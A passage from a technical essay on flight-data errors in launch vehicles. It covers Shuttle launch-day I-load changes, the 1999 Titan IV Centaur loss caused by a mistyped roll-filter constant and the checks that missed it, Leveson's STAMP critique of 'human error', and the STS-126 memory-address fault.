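These uplinks let the ascent team handle late changes together in a short design cycle that began 30 days before launch, instead of treating each one as a separate emergency. Engineers spent two weeks redesigning the affected values and checking the resulting trajectories. In the last two weeks, the organization that integrated the Shuttle's systems independently verified the work, and the program held its readiness reviews. On launch day, Mission Control combined the redesigned values with the DOLILU steering and uplinked them.

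Picka and Glenn's advice on data is particularly relevant to late changes. They object to derived I-loads because of the extra checking they require, but a derived value can also become inconsistent with the value it was calculated from. If someone changes a vehicle mass two weeks before launch and forgets to update a second value calculated from it, the two will disagree, even though each may look reasonable.

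The transfer checks they recommend matter, but the Shuttle could lose data even after a successful transfer. When its computers switched from ascent to entry software, they lost some uplinked values, including the table of landing sites. Picka and Glenn list this as an operating cost and advise future programs to preserve such data across the switch. A memory comparison on the pad could not have shown that a value would still be there at landing.

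They also recommend checking values against limits as early as possible and in as few systems as practical. An engineer who learns of a violation during design can rework the trajectory, but may have to stop the countdown if it is discovered an hour before launch. Having fewer systems reduces the chance that one of them applies an outdated limit. They add that engineers should test the limit checks over the full range of conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

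Their most debatable suggestion is to make every mission-specific value technically open to uplink and use management procedures to limit which ones may change. This would avoid expensive software upgrades like the three above, but it would also remove a barrier that works even when people don't follow the rules.

### Less time for testing

Late values fit the actual vehicle and weather better, but engineers have less time to test them. A patched value was tested in the laboratory as part of a rebuilt load, but the launch-day steering was only simulated on the ground and checked against the rules before it was loaded aboard the orbiter. This looks like a departure from as-flown testing.

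NASA could accept launch-day changes because it had done much of the testing beforehand, on many possible versions of the data. Engineers certified the vehicle using large sets of simulated ascents, each with steering designed for a different recorded wind. On launch day, one group of rules checked that the new steering tables, and the flight they would produce, fell within the range already covered. The software structure also stayed the same, since an uplink replaced known numbers in known places. If the values failed the checks, NASA could wait for another day.

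The limits were defined in advance but were not absolute. Some marked only the edge of what engineers had certified, and the Shuttle might have been able to fly safely beyond them. Managers could approve exceptions to these limits for a good technical reason. Waiving the harder limits, such as those on rotation rates and throttle, required approval at a higher level. Waivers like the one for STS-26 were therefore still possible, but better steering would have made them necessary less often.

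The limits could also be set on the wrong quantity. Bernstein and colleagues describe a weld near the base of the Shuttle's boosters. To monitor it, engineers originally tracked only the vertical load at each support post. In a 1988 ground test, the weld failed even though the highest vertical load was 10 percent lower than in earlier tests. The stress in the weld depended on forces in three directions at all four posts, so engineers replaced the vertical-load indicator with a formula that combined all twelve forces.

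The 42 load indicators applied only from Mach 0.6 upward, which left another gap at lower speeds until the Columbia investigation. While reconstructing the accident, engineers found that the loads on a booster's rear strut had almost exceeded their certified value during the roll maneuver, when the Shuttle turned to its flight heading soon after clearing the tower. NASA then added a launch-day limit for this maneuver from Mach 0.25 to 0.5.

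## The wrong filter constant on the Titan IV Centaur flight of April 1999

Lockheed Martin had months to prepare the Centaur's data, while the engineers who redesigned the Shuttle's steering on launch day had hours. The company's designers issued the correct filter constants in December 1997, and a colleague copied them into the flight's data file in February 1999, almost three months before launch. The 14-month gap between those two steps contributed to the mistake.

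Colonel J. Gregory Pavlovich chaired the Air Force board that investigated the loss, and Leveson bases her account on its 1999 report. The board found that the wrong constant "zeroed any roll rate data". The constant was a tenth of its proper size, so the Centaur's control software received a roll rate of zero or nearly zero however fast the stage was turning about its long axis.

### A missing file and five typed numbers

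The Centaur's navigation unit ran two programs. Honeywell's program processed the sensor measurements and passed the vehicle's position, velocity and roll rate to Lockheed Martin's flight control program, which used them to decide which way the vehicle should point and to command the engines. The wrong constant belonged to Honeywell's program, but Lockheed Martin was responsible for designing and testing its value.

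At Lockheed Martin, the control dynamics group designed the filter constant, and the flight software group put it on the load tape, the file of constants for the navigation unit. On December 23, 1997, the control dynamics group sent the flight software group a memo with the correct values printed on paper. The memo also gave the name and location of an electronic file containing the first 30 constants, and left room for ten more from the avionics group. It included no instruction on whether to use the printed values or the file.

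In early February 1999, a flight software engineer began building the database for the load tape. The database needed more than 700 constants. Several groups supplied them in different formats and at different times, and some had gone through more than one version. The engineer could merge some of them electronically but had to type in others from paper memos. Lockheed Martin had no written procedure for this work and left the method to the engineer.

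The engineer looked for the electronic file named in the memo, but it was no longer there. The engineer started instead from another file, in which only five of the constants for Honeywell's program needed changing. All five belonged to the roll rate filter, and the engineer typed them in by hand.

This was a reasonable way to minimize typing, but the engineer got one exponent wrong. The constant, labeled I1(25), should have been -0.1992476 × 10¹, or -1.992476, but an exponent of zero made it -0.1992476. Leveson's wording leaves unclear whether the engineer typed the wrong exponent or left it out.

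In June 1999, Keith Hall, who headed the US agency that runs spy satellites, told a congressional committee that the cause was "a misplaced decimal point", according to Energy Daily's *NRO Blames Human Error For Launch Mishaps* (1999). That fairly describes the effect, but every digit was right, which made the error harder to see than a wrong digit would have been.

The mass error on the way to STS-130 also started with a missing file, but this time no review or test caught the mistake.

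### A filter that the satellite no longer needed

The five constants controlled a digital filter, a short calculation that passes some frequencies in a signal and weakens others. Milstar carried liquid fuel, which could slosh in its tanks and disturb the measured roll rate. If the Centaur had corrected for each slosh as though the whole vehicle were rolling, the corrections could have made it roll. The filter was meant to keep the Centaur from responding to sloshing at 4 radians per second, about one cycle every 1.6 seconds.

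The satellite's manufacturer had asked for this filter early in the design of the first Milstar. It later decided that filtering at that frequency was unnecessary and told Lockheed Martin. Lockheed Martin kept the filter for consistency on the first flight in 1994, the second in 1995 and the ones that followed. Leveson found no further explanation in the accident report.

Lockheed Martin may have had a sensible reason for keeping the filter. Removing it would have meant changing and retesting software that already worked, which is the usual argument for freezing code. But the filter still ran and needed five correct constants on every flight, so keeping it left the risk of a data error even though the filter no longer had a purpose.

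Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compares this decision with one behind the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its engineers had reused, for "commonality", navigation software from Ariane 4, including functions that the new rocket didn't need. One of those functions failed during the ascent because it wasn't designed for the new rocket's speed, and the rocket lost its guidance. The Titan failure came from a mistyped constant, but in both cases the engineers had left an unneeded function running where it could affect the flight.

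### How a factor of ten silenced the signal

Leveson describes the filter only as an algorithm with five constants, so the calculation below is a reconstruction. It assumes a second-order digital filter, a very common type that happens to have five constants:

yₙ = b₀xₙ + b₁xₙ₋₁ + b₂xₙ₋₂ − a₁yₙ₋₁ − a₂yₙ₋₂

Here xₙ is the newest measurement of the roll rate and yₙ is the filter's output. The filter combines the last three measurements with its previous two outputs. The reconstruction also assumes that I1(25) was a₁, the first of the two feedback coefficients. A value just above -2 is typical for that coefficient when a filter takes many readings per cycle of the motion it handles.

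Suppose that the vehicle rolls at a constant rate X, and the output has settled at Y. Every x in the formula is then X and every y is Y, so

Y × (1 + a₁ + a₂) = X × (b₀ + b₁ + b₂)

The steady gain, Y divided by X, is therefore

gain = (b₀ + b₁ + b₂) / (1 + a₁ + a₂)

The typing error changed only a₁, so it affected only the denominator of this fraction. With the intended constant, the denominator is a₂ − 0.992476. For the filter to be stable, so that its output dies away after a disturbance, the denominator must be above zero and a₂ must be below 1. So a₂ was between 0.992476 and 1, and the intended denominator was less than 0.0076.

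With the mistyped constant, the bottom becomes a₂ + 0.8007524, which is about 1.8. The gain falls by the ratio of the two:

| a₂ | 1 + a₁ + a₂ as intended | 1 + a₁ + a₂ as typed | Gain falls by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 0.000524 | 1.793752 | 3,423 |
| 0.995 | 0.002524 | 1.795752 | 711 |
| 0.999 | 0.006524 | 1.799752 | 276 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.007524 | 1.800752 | 239 |

Whatever the real value of a₂, the signal shrank by a factor of at least about 239. If the filter was meant to pass a steady roll rate unchanged, a real roll of 1 degree per second would have come out as no more than 0.0042 degrees per second. After a minute the stage would have turned 60 degrees, but the reported rates would have added up to at most a quarter of a degree. This fits the board's finding that the reported rate was zero or close to it.

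The effect is so large because the intended constants nearly cancel. If a₂ is 0.995 and the roll is steady, the three b terms add only about a quarter of one percent of the true rate at each step, and feedback from earlier outputs builds this up to the full rate. Cutting a₁ to a tenth of its intended value removes most of that feedback, so the output settles at about 0.14 percent of the true rate.

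Much smaller errors in the constant would also have mattered. With the same a₂, entering -1.990 instead of -1.992476, a difference of about an eighth of one percent, would have halved the gain. Entering -1.996 would have made the filter unstable. The mistyped constant left the filter stable, so its output contained no wild numbers that might have revealed the error, and instead indicated that the vehicle was almost motionless.

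Other descriptions of the constant fit the evidence less well. *Some Experience with Rockets on Software Quality & Integration* (Craig, 2010), a set of slides from NASA's launch services program, calls it a roll sensor gain that was off by an order of magnitude. If the software had simply multiplied the measured rate by this number, a value ten times too small would have made the rate ten times too small, not near zero. The constant is also unlikely to have been b₁, which multiplies an earlier measurement. In a filter that blocks a single frequency, b₁ can be close to -2 too (with b₀ and b₂ equal to 1), but the same typing error would then have increased the gain by a factor of about 239.

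If the filter did have the assumed form, Lockheed Martin could have disabled it without changing the code by setting b₀ to 1 and the other four constants to zero, which makes each output equal to the newest measurement. Engineers would still have had to test the flight control program with unfiltered rates, but the load tape would have contained five simple numbers instead of five that depended on one another to several decimal places.

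### Three burns

The rocket lifted off from Pad 40 at 12:30 p.m. local time on April 30, 1999, after rain and lightning delayed preparations, according to Cleary's *Atlas and Titan Space Operations at Cape Canaveral 1993 — 2006*. The Titan's own stages worked normally. The Centaur then had to fire its main engines three times, first to reach a low parking orbit, then to enter a long elliptical transfer orbit, and finally to make the orbit circular at about 22,300 miles, where a satellite takes a day to circle the Earth. Between burns the Centaur would coast, rolling to even out its temperature and using small hydrazine thrusters to control its orientation and settle the propellant in its tanks.

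Losing the roll rate was serious because a control system normally needs to know both where the vehicle is pointing and how fast it is turning. A simple textbook controller calculates its correction as

correction = −k × (angle error) − c × (rate of turn)

The first term pushes the vehicle back toward the right angle, and the second slows its turn as it gets there. If the reported rate is always zero, the second term disappears. The vehicle then reaches the right angle still turning and overshoots, and the first term pushes it back again. Any delay in the system makes this worse, because the push continues after the vehicle has passed the right angle, so each swing can be larger than the last. The Centaur's control program was certainly more elaborate than this, but the stage behaved in much the same way.

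During the first burn, the Centaur rolled back and forth instead of rolling to its intended orientation. The filter, which was meant to stop the Centaur from reacting to sloshing in the satellite, caused this motion, which made the liquid propellant in the Centaur's own tanks slosh. The moving liquid pushed the vehicle about unpredictably and disturbed the flow of fuel to the engines.

By the end of the burn, about 11 minutes and 35 seconds after liftoff, the oscillation had begun to affect pitch and yaw, the vehicle's two other directions of rotation. The motion also disturbed the acceleration that the control program used to time the engine shutdown. The program shut the engines down at the wrong time, leaving the Centaur too slow and in the wrong parking orbit.

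The stage was tumbling when it entered the first coast. Its thrusters fired repeatedly to steady it and brought pitch and yaw under control late in the coast, although the stage was still rocking in roll. These firings used almost 85 percent of the hydrazine, with two main-engine burns and another coast still to come.

The Centaur was pointing the right way when its engines restarted 1 hour, 6 minutes and 28 seconds after liftoff. It soon began to roll back and forth again, in growing swings. The second burn was longer than the first, so the oscillation had more time to build up. The commands to correct the roll became so large that they left no capacity to control pitch and yaw. About two minutes into the burn, the Centaur lost control of roll, pitch and yaw. It tumbled for the rest of the burn, and because its thrust kept changing direction, it could not reach the planned speed.

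After the engines shut down, the thrusters fired to stop the tumbling but ran out of hydrazine about 12 minutes later. The third burn began early, 2 hours, 34 minutes and 15 seconds after liftoff, and was too short. The stage tumbled throughout, and no system on board could steady it.

In Leveson's chronology, the Centaur used most of its hydrazine during the coast after the first burn and still had some when the second burn ended. This doesn't support the simpler explanation in The Space Review's *Launch failures*, that maneuvering during the first burn used so much hydrazine that the Centaur lost control in the second. The missing roll rate was enough to make the vehicle unstable again, so more hydrazine would probably not have saved the mission.

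The vehicle was rolling, but the control program responded as it correctly would to one that wasn't. In principle, the program could have detected that its roll commands seemed to have no effect on the reported rate. The accident report doesn't discuss whether such a check was possible, and Leveson cautions that the Centaur may have had no safe way to respond even if its software had detected the problem. Switching to the unfiltered rate might have been a safe response, since the satellite no longer needed the filter, but this is speculation without the details of the design.

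### A useless orbit

Observers on the ground at first thought the launch had gone well. At 5:30 that afternoon, General Randall Starbuck, who commanded the Air Force wing at Cape Canaveral, announced that tracking radars had not found Milstar in its proper transfer orbit. Sietzen reported in *Milstar Possibly Lost* (1999) that the Air Force wasn't yet sure the satellite was in orbit at all.

The mission director had ordered controllers to turn the satellite on early to try to save it, but they couldn't make contact for about three hours and didn't gain control until 6 hours and 14 minutes after liftoff. Leveson gives the orbit as 549 by 3,347 miles, so even its highest point was only about 15 percent of the intended altitude. A satellite in that orbit circles the Earth about nine times a day instead of once, so it cannot stay over one region as this kind of communications satellite is supposed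 to.

The tumbling had also damaged the satellite, which still seems to have worked as designed under conditions it was never meant to face. Leveson concludes that the controllers could not have saved the mission. The Air Force declared it a failure on May 4. Controllers then moved Milstar to an orbit where it was less likely to endanger other satellites and shut it down on May 10.

The satellite and launcher together cost about $1.23 billion. The Air Force had not insured the payload, according to Craig, and Cleary counts the loss among the costliest unmanned mission losses in Cape Canaveral's history.

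It was also the third Titan IV mission to fail in less than nine months. In August 1998, electrical shorts disrupted the guidance of a rocket carrying a spy satellite, and it broke up about 40 seconds after liftoff. On April 9, 1999, two parts of another rocket's upper stage failed to separate properly because, according to The Space Review, someone had wrapped insulating tape over an electrical connector. Investigators traced both failures to faulty hardware.

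## Why every check on the Titan constant passed

The engineer typed the wrong filter constant in February 1999, and the Centaur flew with it on April 30. Before launch, Lockheed Martin's engineers, quality assurance staff and test laboratory all checked some part of the flight's software, as did Analex, the contractor responsible for independent verification and validation. Colonel Pavlovich's board blamed the loss on the whole process, which "did not detect and correct" one person's typing error. Leveson goes through the board's findings group by group and explains what each check compared.

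### The only comparison with the design

Only one person, the control dynamics engineer responsible for the first 30 constants, compared the constants on the load tape with the ones the designers had chosen. When the tape was ready, he went to the flight software group's offices and checked a printout of it by eye against the list in the December 1997 memo.

The two documents used different number formats. Suppose the memo gave the constant as -1.992476 and the printout used a common computer notation in which the last two digits give the power of ten. The correct entry would have read -0.1992476E+01, and the mistyped one read -0.1992476E+00. Both have the same seven digits in the same order, and those are what a reader naturally compares. The engineer had three values to cross-check for each constant, and he signed off the list without noticing the exponent.

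Leveson suggests he might have taken more care if he had known more about the tape. He didn't know that a colleague had typed the values by hand, so he had little reason to expect a typing error. He also didn't know that no simulation would use the tape's values before launch.

Neither engineer's supervisor caught the mistake. The flight software supervisor did not check the typed values, and the head of the control dynamics section did not review the signed report. After that, no formal step compared the tape with the design.

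Lockheed Martin's software quality assurance staff confirmed that the report had all the proper signatures. They also verified checksums, short numbers calculated from a file's contents to show whether a copy has changed, and stamped the finished products. A file with a wrong constant still has a valid checksum. The company's quality plan required the staff to check whether each step was done, not how well, and they left the constants to the two engineering groups.

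### Tests that used other numbers

Honeywell had written and tested the program that contained the filter, but it didn't have the load tape. A Lockheed Martin laboratory called FAST (Flight Analogous Simulation Test) was responsible for testing Honeywell's program together with the flight control program. The laboratory ran the real flight control software, but it took the filter values from a simulation file that engineers had built from the correct design figures, so the simulated Centaur had a working filter.

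The laboratory could run with a flight's actual filter constants, but most of the engineers working there in 1999 didn't know this. The knowledge had disappeared during the mergers and reorganizations that combined parts of General Dynamics, Martin Marietta and Lockheed.

Analex divided its work between two offices. The Denver office checked that the flight software correctly implemented the autopilot's design, and its simulations used default filter constants. Its engineers believed the real constants weren't worth loading, because their simulation treated the vehicle as a rigid body and would not exercise the filter enough to validate them.

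This reasoning was only partly right. A rigid body has no fuel sloshing inside it, so the simulation could not show whether the filter suppressed sloshing. But the wrong constant also wiped out the ordinary roll rate, which a rigid-body simulation does include. Engineers on the first Ariane 5 had made a similar misjudgment. According to Leveson's survey of spacecraft accidents, they replaced the rocket's navigation unit with simulated output in their system tests, although the inquiry later found they could have included almost all of the real unit.

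The Denver office did examine the flight's actual numbers in another way. It checked that the constants were within range and had survived conversion from one format to another, and it compared them bit by bit with the firing tables, the flight's official list of values. The firing tables contained the same wrong constant, so the comparison found no discrepancy. Lockheed Martin had supplied the reference data as the "truth baseline" and had taken them from the report that the control dynamics engineer signed, so the independent contractor's check of the data depended on one man's reading of a printout.

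It would have been hard to set range-check limits that were both practical and tight enough to catch harmful errors. In the earlier reconstruction of the filter, this constant could be anywhere between about -2 and 2 without necessarily making the filter unstable. Yet an error of an eighth of one percent could have halved the filter's output. Limits narrow enough to exclude such errors would have amounted to comparing the constant with its design value.

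Analex's Cleveland office validated the autopilot's design using an engineering report that gave the constant correctly as -1.992476. The office had no duty to look at the tape, and nobody sent it the file of flight constants. Analex therefore had the right number in Cleveland and the wrong one in Denver, but its procedures didn't require anyone to compare them.

| Check | What it used or compared | Why the error got through |
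|---|---|---|
| Control dynamics engineer | Printout of the tape against the 1997 memo | The number formats differed and he overlooked the exponent |
| Two supervisors | Nothing | Neither reviewed the typed values |
| Quality assurance | Signatures and checksums | A wrong value affects neither |
| FAST laboratory | Flight software with filter values from the design | The test left out the tape's constants |
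| Analex-Denver, simulation | Flight software with default constants | The test left out the tape's constants |
| Analex-Denver, data checks | Permitted ranges, and the firing tables | The value was in range and matched its own copy |
| Analex-Cleveland | The correct design value | The tape was outside the office's task |

The FAST laboratory tested the software with data from the design, Analex-Denver tested it with default data, and the Centaur flew with a third set that no one had simulated. The Shuttle's contractors, by contrast, ran their last tests with the mission's own I-loads.

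After the accident, Lockheed Martin's laboratory and Analex-Denver both found that they would have caught the error with their existing equipment if they had run their simulations with the constants on the tape.

A much smaller check might also have caught the error. The reconstructed filter should have passed a steady roll rate almost unchanged, but with the constants as typed it would have passed less than half a percent of it. An engineer could have found this with one division, using only the numbers on the tape. Aviation's DO-178C standard calls for this kind of consistency check, in which values are tested together.

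Most of the people involved misunderstood what the others were doing. The flight software group didn't know that Analex tested with default values. Analex-Denver didn't know that someone had typed the filter constants by hand, or that Cleveland was checking only the design. The government's software inspectors, from the Defense Contract Management Command, didn't know that neither Lockheed Martin's simulation nor Cleveland's review had covered the constants. Each group could reasonably do a limited job as long as another group covered the rest, but on the load tape, Leveson writes, "everyone thought someone else was doing it."

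### Low roll rates on the launch pad

Engineers had another chance to find the error after they first loaded the tape into the rocket on April 14. From then on, the navigation unit ran with the wrong constant while the Centaur stood on the pad.

A rocket on the pad turns with the Earth at 15 degrees an hour. At Cape Canaveral's latitude, an upright rocket should measure about 7.2 degrees an hour of this rotation as roll. In the reconstruction, the mistyped constant would have cut the reading to 0.03 degrees an hour or less. This agrees with Leveson's statement that the software consistently reported a roll rate of zero.

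About a week before launch, Lockheed Martin staff at the Cape noticed that the filtered roll rates were much lower than expected. They couldn't explain the difference, and neither could the more specialized guidance engineers at the site, who told them to call the control dynamics group in Denver. On Friday, April 23, a guidance engineer phoned the head of that group, who was out of his office. She left a voicemail saying that the roll rate had changed significantly when the latest filter coefficients went in, and asked him to call back. She also emailed her supervisor, who was on vacation until Monday.

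Her message pointed directly to the faulty data. In Denver, the head of control dynamics listened to it with the engineer who had designed the filter and originally specified its values. They called the supervisor at the Cape, who had just returned and couldn't find the email while they were on the phone. He said he would call back, and the engineer left the room. When the supervisor had read the email, he and the head of control dynamics talked again, without the engineer. The head of control dynamics explained that the tape loaded on April 14 had changed the filter values, so they should expect the roll rates to change too. Both men accepted this.

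The explanation was true, but it would have fitted almost any reading, and no one worked out what the new reading should be. A filter that blocks motion repeating every 1.6 seconds should leave the Earth's slow, steady rotation almost untouched, so the right constants should hardly have changed the roll rate. The designer could probably have said so quickly if he had seen the figures. But nobody in Denver asked for a copy of the data or spoke to the guidance engineer or to the colleague at the Cape who had also questioned the readings.

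More warnings appeared on launch day. An engineer with the Third Space Launch Squadron, the Air Force unit that ran launch operations, noticed the low roll rates and ran a programmed test to see if the gyroscopes were working. The test showed that they were sensing the Earth's rotation correctly. But the test program had applied default constants to the measurements, which bypassed the faulty filter. The normal result should have pointed to the software as the problem, but the ground crew apparently didn't know about the defaults, so the engineer could easily have concluded that the whole chain was sound.

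Another engineer from the squadron saw the roll data when the service tower was moved away from the rocket. He had no instructions for reviewing the data and no reference value to compare it with. According to the board, the engineers could have identified the problem that day by monitoring the roll rates, or by adding them up over time and plotting the total. Wind and vibration push the readings both ways and tend to cancel out in the total, while the Earth's rotation keeps adding to it. After ten minutes the total roll should have been about 1.2 degrees, but with the wrong constant it would have stayed near zero.

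Several people noticed the symptom and took some action, but none of them was responsible for seeing the matter through. Staff were also unsure how to report, analyze and track what they had seen, because it counted as a "concern" at Lockheed Martin and not a "deviation". The only known report of the fault that wrecked the mission went out in a voicemail and an email.

The Space Review reports that engineers spotted the bad constant in guidance simulations and thought it unimportant. This is hard to reconcile with Leveson's more detailed account, in which no simulation used the constant and the engineers saw strange readings without learning their cause. The difference matters because The Space Review's version implies that someone knowingly accepted a wrong number.

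### Mature software and untested data

The board could not find anyone in charge of producing and checking the Centaur's flight software as a whole. Lockheed Martin had inherited the process from the early years of the Titan/Centaur program, and many of the people who designed it had left. Those who remained understood their own steps, but according to Leveson, nobody knew enough about all the steps to realize that the process included no test with the actual load tape.

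The division of work between companies also made the filter easy to overlook. Lockheed Martin's engineers, Analex and the government inspectors concentrated on Lockheed Martin's own flight control program and knew little about Honeywell's program, which contained the filter.

Meanwhile, the Air Force was changing its supervision of the contractor from "oversight", in which its staff checked individual tasks, to "insight", in which they were supposed to monitor the contractor's processes. The Air Force cut staff but had no detailed plan for the change, and the squadron's plan was still a draft on launch day. The squadron's remaining engineers decided for themselves which readings to watch and how closely.

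The program office that bought the rocket had no one working full-time on the Titan/Centaur software. It had help from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that gives the Air Force technical advice, but had cut that support by more than half since 1994. The office reasoned that the software was "mature, stable, and had not experienced problems in the past", and that its limited resources were better spent on hardware.

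This was a sensible judgment about frozen code, but it didn't apply to the load tape, because the first two Milstar flights could not have tested a number that an engineer typed in 1999.

Lockheed Martin's quality assurance engineers made the same mistake in a formal risk analysis. They rated each area by how often it had caused trouble on past launches, found no earlier problems with the constants and classified the work as low risk. They did not consider which steps could destroy a mission if done wrong. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare error won't occur. Even if one tape in twenty contained a serious mistake, there would be about a 60 percent chance of ten flights in a row with no such mistake.

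Cost and schedule may have contributed. The Space Review describes an Air Force effort to launch four Titan IVs in less than a year, two of them within a month, after a decade of delays. Thomas Young, a former president of Martin Marietta, led a 16-member review of Lockheed Martin's space and missile business after the failures, and told Warwick of Flight International that it had found "more emphasis on cost than appropriate". A wider Defense Department assessment, described in *Air Force releases space launch review results* (Getsy, 1999), attributed the Titan IV failures partly to deficiencies in engineering and workmanship. None of this proves that a particular budget cut led to the loss of Milstar. The control dynamics engineer did carry out his check, and the FAST laboratory did run its tests, so the problem at those two points was how they did the work, not a lack of staff.

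### Leveson's case against "human error"

Keith Hall's explanation to Congress, a misplaced decimal point, was accurate but incomplete, and Leveson objects to stopping there. In her view, investigators usually trace events backward from an accident until they reach one they can call the root cause, and where they stop is largely arbitrary. They tend to pick an event that is familiar, breaks a rule, has a known remedy or is politically acceptable. They often settle on a person's mistake, partly because it is hard to trace what led the person to make it.

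She gives the example of American helicopters shot down by friendly fire over Iraq in 1994. The official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the required radio frequency, which makes them look partly responsible. According to an independent account, their commander had exempted helicopters from that rule for another safety reason, so the pilots were following orders.

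Leveson's alternative is STAMP, which stands for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats an accident as a failure of control. An analyst first writes down the constraints that would have kept the system safe, such as "testers must use the software and data that will fly". The next step is to identify who or what was supposed to enforce each constraint, from the onboard computer up to the government, and to ask why this didn't work. Any controller needs four things:

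- a goal
- some means of acting on the system
- a reasonably accurate model of the system's state
- feedback to keep that model up to date

A thermostat has all four in simple form. If its thermometer sticks at 20 degrees, the thermostat will let the house freeze while working as designed.

Like a thermostat with a stuck thermometer, the Centaur's flight control program acted on wrong readings from the faulty filter. Leveson finds similar faults among the people involved. The laboratory's engineers had a wrong model of their own equipment, the ground crew of the gyroscope test, and the control dynamics group of how the tape was produced. The guidance engineer's observation was the feedback that could have corrected these models, but there was no reliable channel for passing it to anyone who understood the filter.

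A simpler view is that Lockheed Martin needed one end-to-end test with the real tape. It had a laboratory that could run the test, and the error was large enough to show. A company can arrange such a test quickly, whereas better communication and a healthier attitude to software risk take years to develop and are hard to measure. Leveson gives this view some support. She argues that in most software accidents the software correctly implemented the wrong requirements, but concedes that the Titan loss, "a typo in a software load tape", may be an exception.

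Following the old rule of aerospace testing, "test what you fly", would have exposed the error in the Titan constant. Nobody had to foresee trouble with the roll filter or guess which of 700 constants was wrong, and Leveson finds no reasonable explanation for the failure to follow the rule. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she warns that after an accident it is always easy to find a test that would have exposed the error and hard to prove that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. That warning has less force here than usual because the rule already called for the test.

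She suggests that safety engineers could have identified the filter constants as critical and put special controls on them. That would have depended on someone recognizing the constants' importance, and only the control dynamics engineers understood the filter. Running the whole tape in a simulator also has the advantage that nobody needs to know in advance which constants matter.

Still, the simpler view doesn't explain why no one ran the test. The laboratory once had people who knew how to use real constants, and the company lost that knowledge without noticing. Analex-Denver considered the matter but made a technical misjudgment, which Lockheed Martin and the government approved as part of its plan. Without someone responsible for the whole process, a test added after the accident could disappear the same way at the next merger. Leveson's analysis is more useful for understanding how to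 keep a check going for years.

No single test would have caught every bad constant. If a smaller error had only halved the roll rate, a simulated flight might have stayed within its limits, as the STS-130 trajectories did with a wrong mass. An automatic comparison of the tape with the design values would have caught both the actual error and the smaller one, because subtraction reveals a difference even when two numbers look alike on paper. A wrong design value would pass that comparison but might fail the simulation. The two checks together take little effort, and each catches most of the errors the other misses.

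"Human error" is therefore too shallow an explanation, as Leveson says, because anyone who types hundreds of numbers will sometimes get one wrong, and the process made no serious provision for that. The Space Review, after listing one-person mistakes that ruined launches, concludes that an undetected mistake is an error by the whole organization. But that doesn't mean every fault in a STAMP analysis mattered equally. If someone had tested the tape in the simulator, the mission would probably have survived the staff cuts, the vague quality plan and the missing safety program. No other reform would have saved the mission as surely, unless it led someone to run that test or compare the numbers properly. STAMP deliberately avoids naming a root cause, so it produces a long list of faults with little indication of which to fix first.

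### Writing down what a test leaves out

NASA's current approach tries to combine the rule about testing with some of the management that Leveson wants around it. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues describe a process for the Artemis lunar program in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*. They accept that engineers can't always follow the rule, because some Artemis spacecraft will meet for the first time in orbit around the Moon, and others can't be joined in Earth's gravity. So for every planned test, engineers must compare the test setup with the real mission, file an "exception" for each difference, and state how it could affect the crew and the mission.

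None of those obstacles applied to the Centaur's constants, which the laboratory could simply load. Under such a process, someone at the FAST laboratory or Analex-Denver would have had to write that the simulation used different filter values from the ones due to fly, and then describe the possible result. Asking a control dynamics engineer to describe it might have been enough to get the real constants into the test. But the process depends on people knowing that a difference exists, and the crew at the Cape did not know that the gyroscope test used default values.

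Gill and colleagues also describe a Shuttle case in which a routine label hid a risk. Before STS-93, which flew in July 1999, technicians had used two small pins to plug damaged oxygen tubes in one main engine. NASA classed this as a standard repair and did not fire the engine again before flight. A pin came out during the launch and damaged the engine's nozzle. Nineteen such pins had come out in earlier ground tests, all but one in the first firing after the repair, so a single test firing would probably have revealed the problem. Managers missed the pattern because standard repairs didn't come to their attention, just as "low risk" constants didn't come to the attention of Lockheed Martin's quality engineers.

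### What the accident report leaves open

Leveson praises the board for looking well beyond the typing error, but its report leaves gaps about management decisions. It mentions neither a safety program at Lockheed Martin nor any hazard analysis, and she infers that probably neither existed. It doesn't establish whether the Air Force program office kept responsibility for safety or delegated it to the contractor. The report is also vague about the duties of the Defense Contract Management Command and the Aerospace Corporation, so it isn't clear whether each thought another was watching the software process.

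The report also gives little detail about the launch site. It doesn't explain why managers gave the squadron's engineers no procedure for reviewing the roll data, or whether there was a formal system for reporting anomalies that the staff bypassed. Leveson suspects complacency, a common assumption that testing has removed all errors from software, but she labels this speculation. She also wonders whether the people who noticed the low roll rates each believed that someone else was dealing with them. The board could have asked them, but its report doesn't answer the question.

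## Three later flights with faulty flight data: STS-126, Soyuz-Fregat and Ariane 5 VA241

Flight data can cause a failure even when nobody makes a typing error like the one on the Titan. In November 2008, correct commands aboard the Space Shuttle were stored at memory addresses from which the hardware couldn't send them. In November 2017, a Russian Fregat upper stage pointed the wrong way because its software could not handle a new combination of launch site and heading. Two months later, a European Ariane 5 flew 20 degrees off course because its navigation units were set to the usual alignment angle, but the mission needed a different one.

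### STS-126: correct commands at the wrong addresses

The Shuttle Endeavour lifted off for the International Space Station on November 14, 2008. *STS-126 Space Shuttle Mission Report* (Fricke, 2009) describes two faults that appeared soon after Endeavour reached orbit. The onboard computers failed to configure the payload signal processor, a unit that sends commands to the cargo by cable or radio. They also failed to switch communications automatically between the Shuttle's S-band and Ku-band antennas.

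Engineers traced both faults to one change in OI-33, the flight software release that first flew on STS-126. In 2007, programmers had corrected how the software reported rejected commands to the ground. The correction needed one new halfword (16 bits) of data, which they put in the middle of a compool, a block of memory that several parts of the program share. This shifted some of the data after it by one address.

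The fault was in the released software, not in a change to one of the mission's I-loads, so it would have affected any mission that flew OI-33 without a patch. But it was still a data-handling fault, because the commands kept their correct values and the logic that issued them had not changed.

The problem was in the input/output processor, the hardware that passed data from the computer to other equipment. According to *DR126366 Causal Analysis and Corrective/Preventive Actions* (Magley, 2009), this processor could fetch outgoing data only from even addresses. When the program specified an odd address, the processor fetched the data at the even address just below it. The table uses Magley's example of addresses 0276 and 0277; the neighboring addresses are invented.

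| Address | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0274 | Item A | New item |
| 0275 | Item B | Item A |
| 0276 | Command | Item B |
| 0277 | Item C | Command |

After the change, the program requests the command at 0277, its new address, but the processor goes to 0276 and sends item B. A programmer who read the compool would find the right command, and a bit-by-bit comparison of two copies would pass. In this simple layout, adding two halfwords instead of one would have caused no trouble, because the command would have moved from one even address to another.

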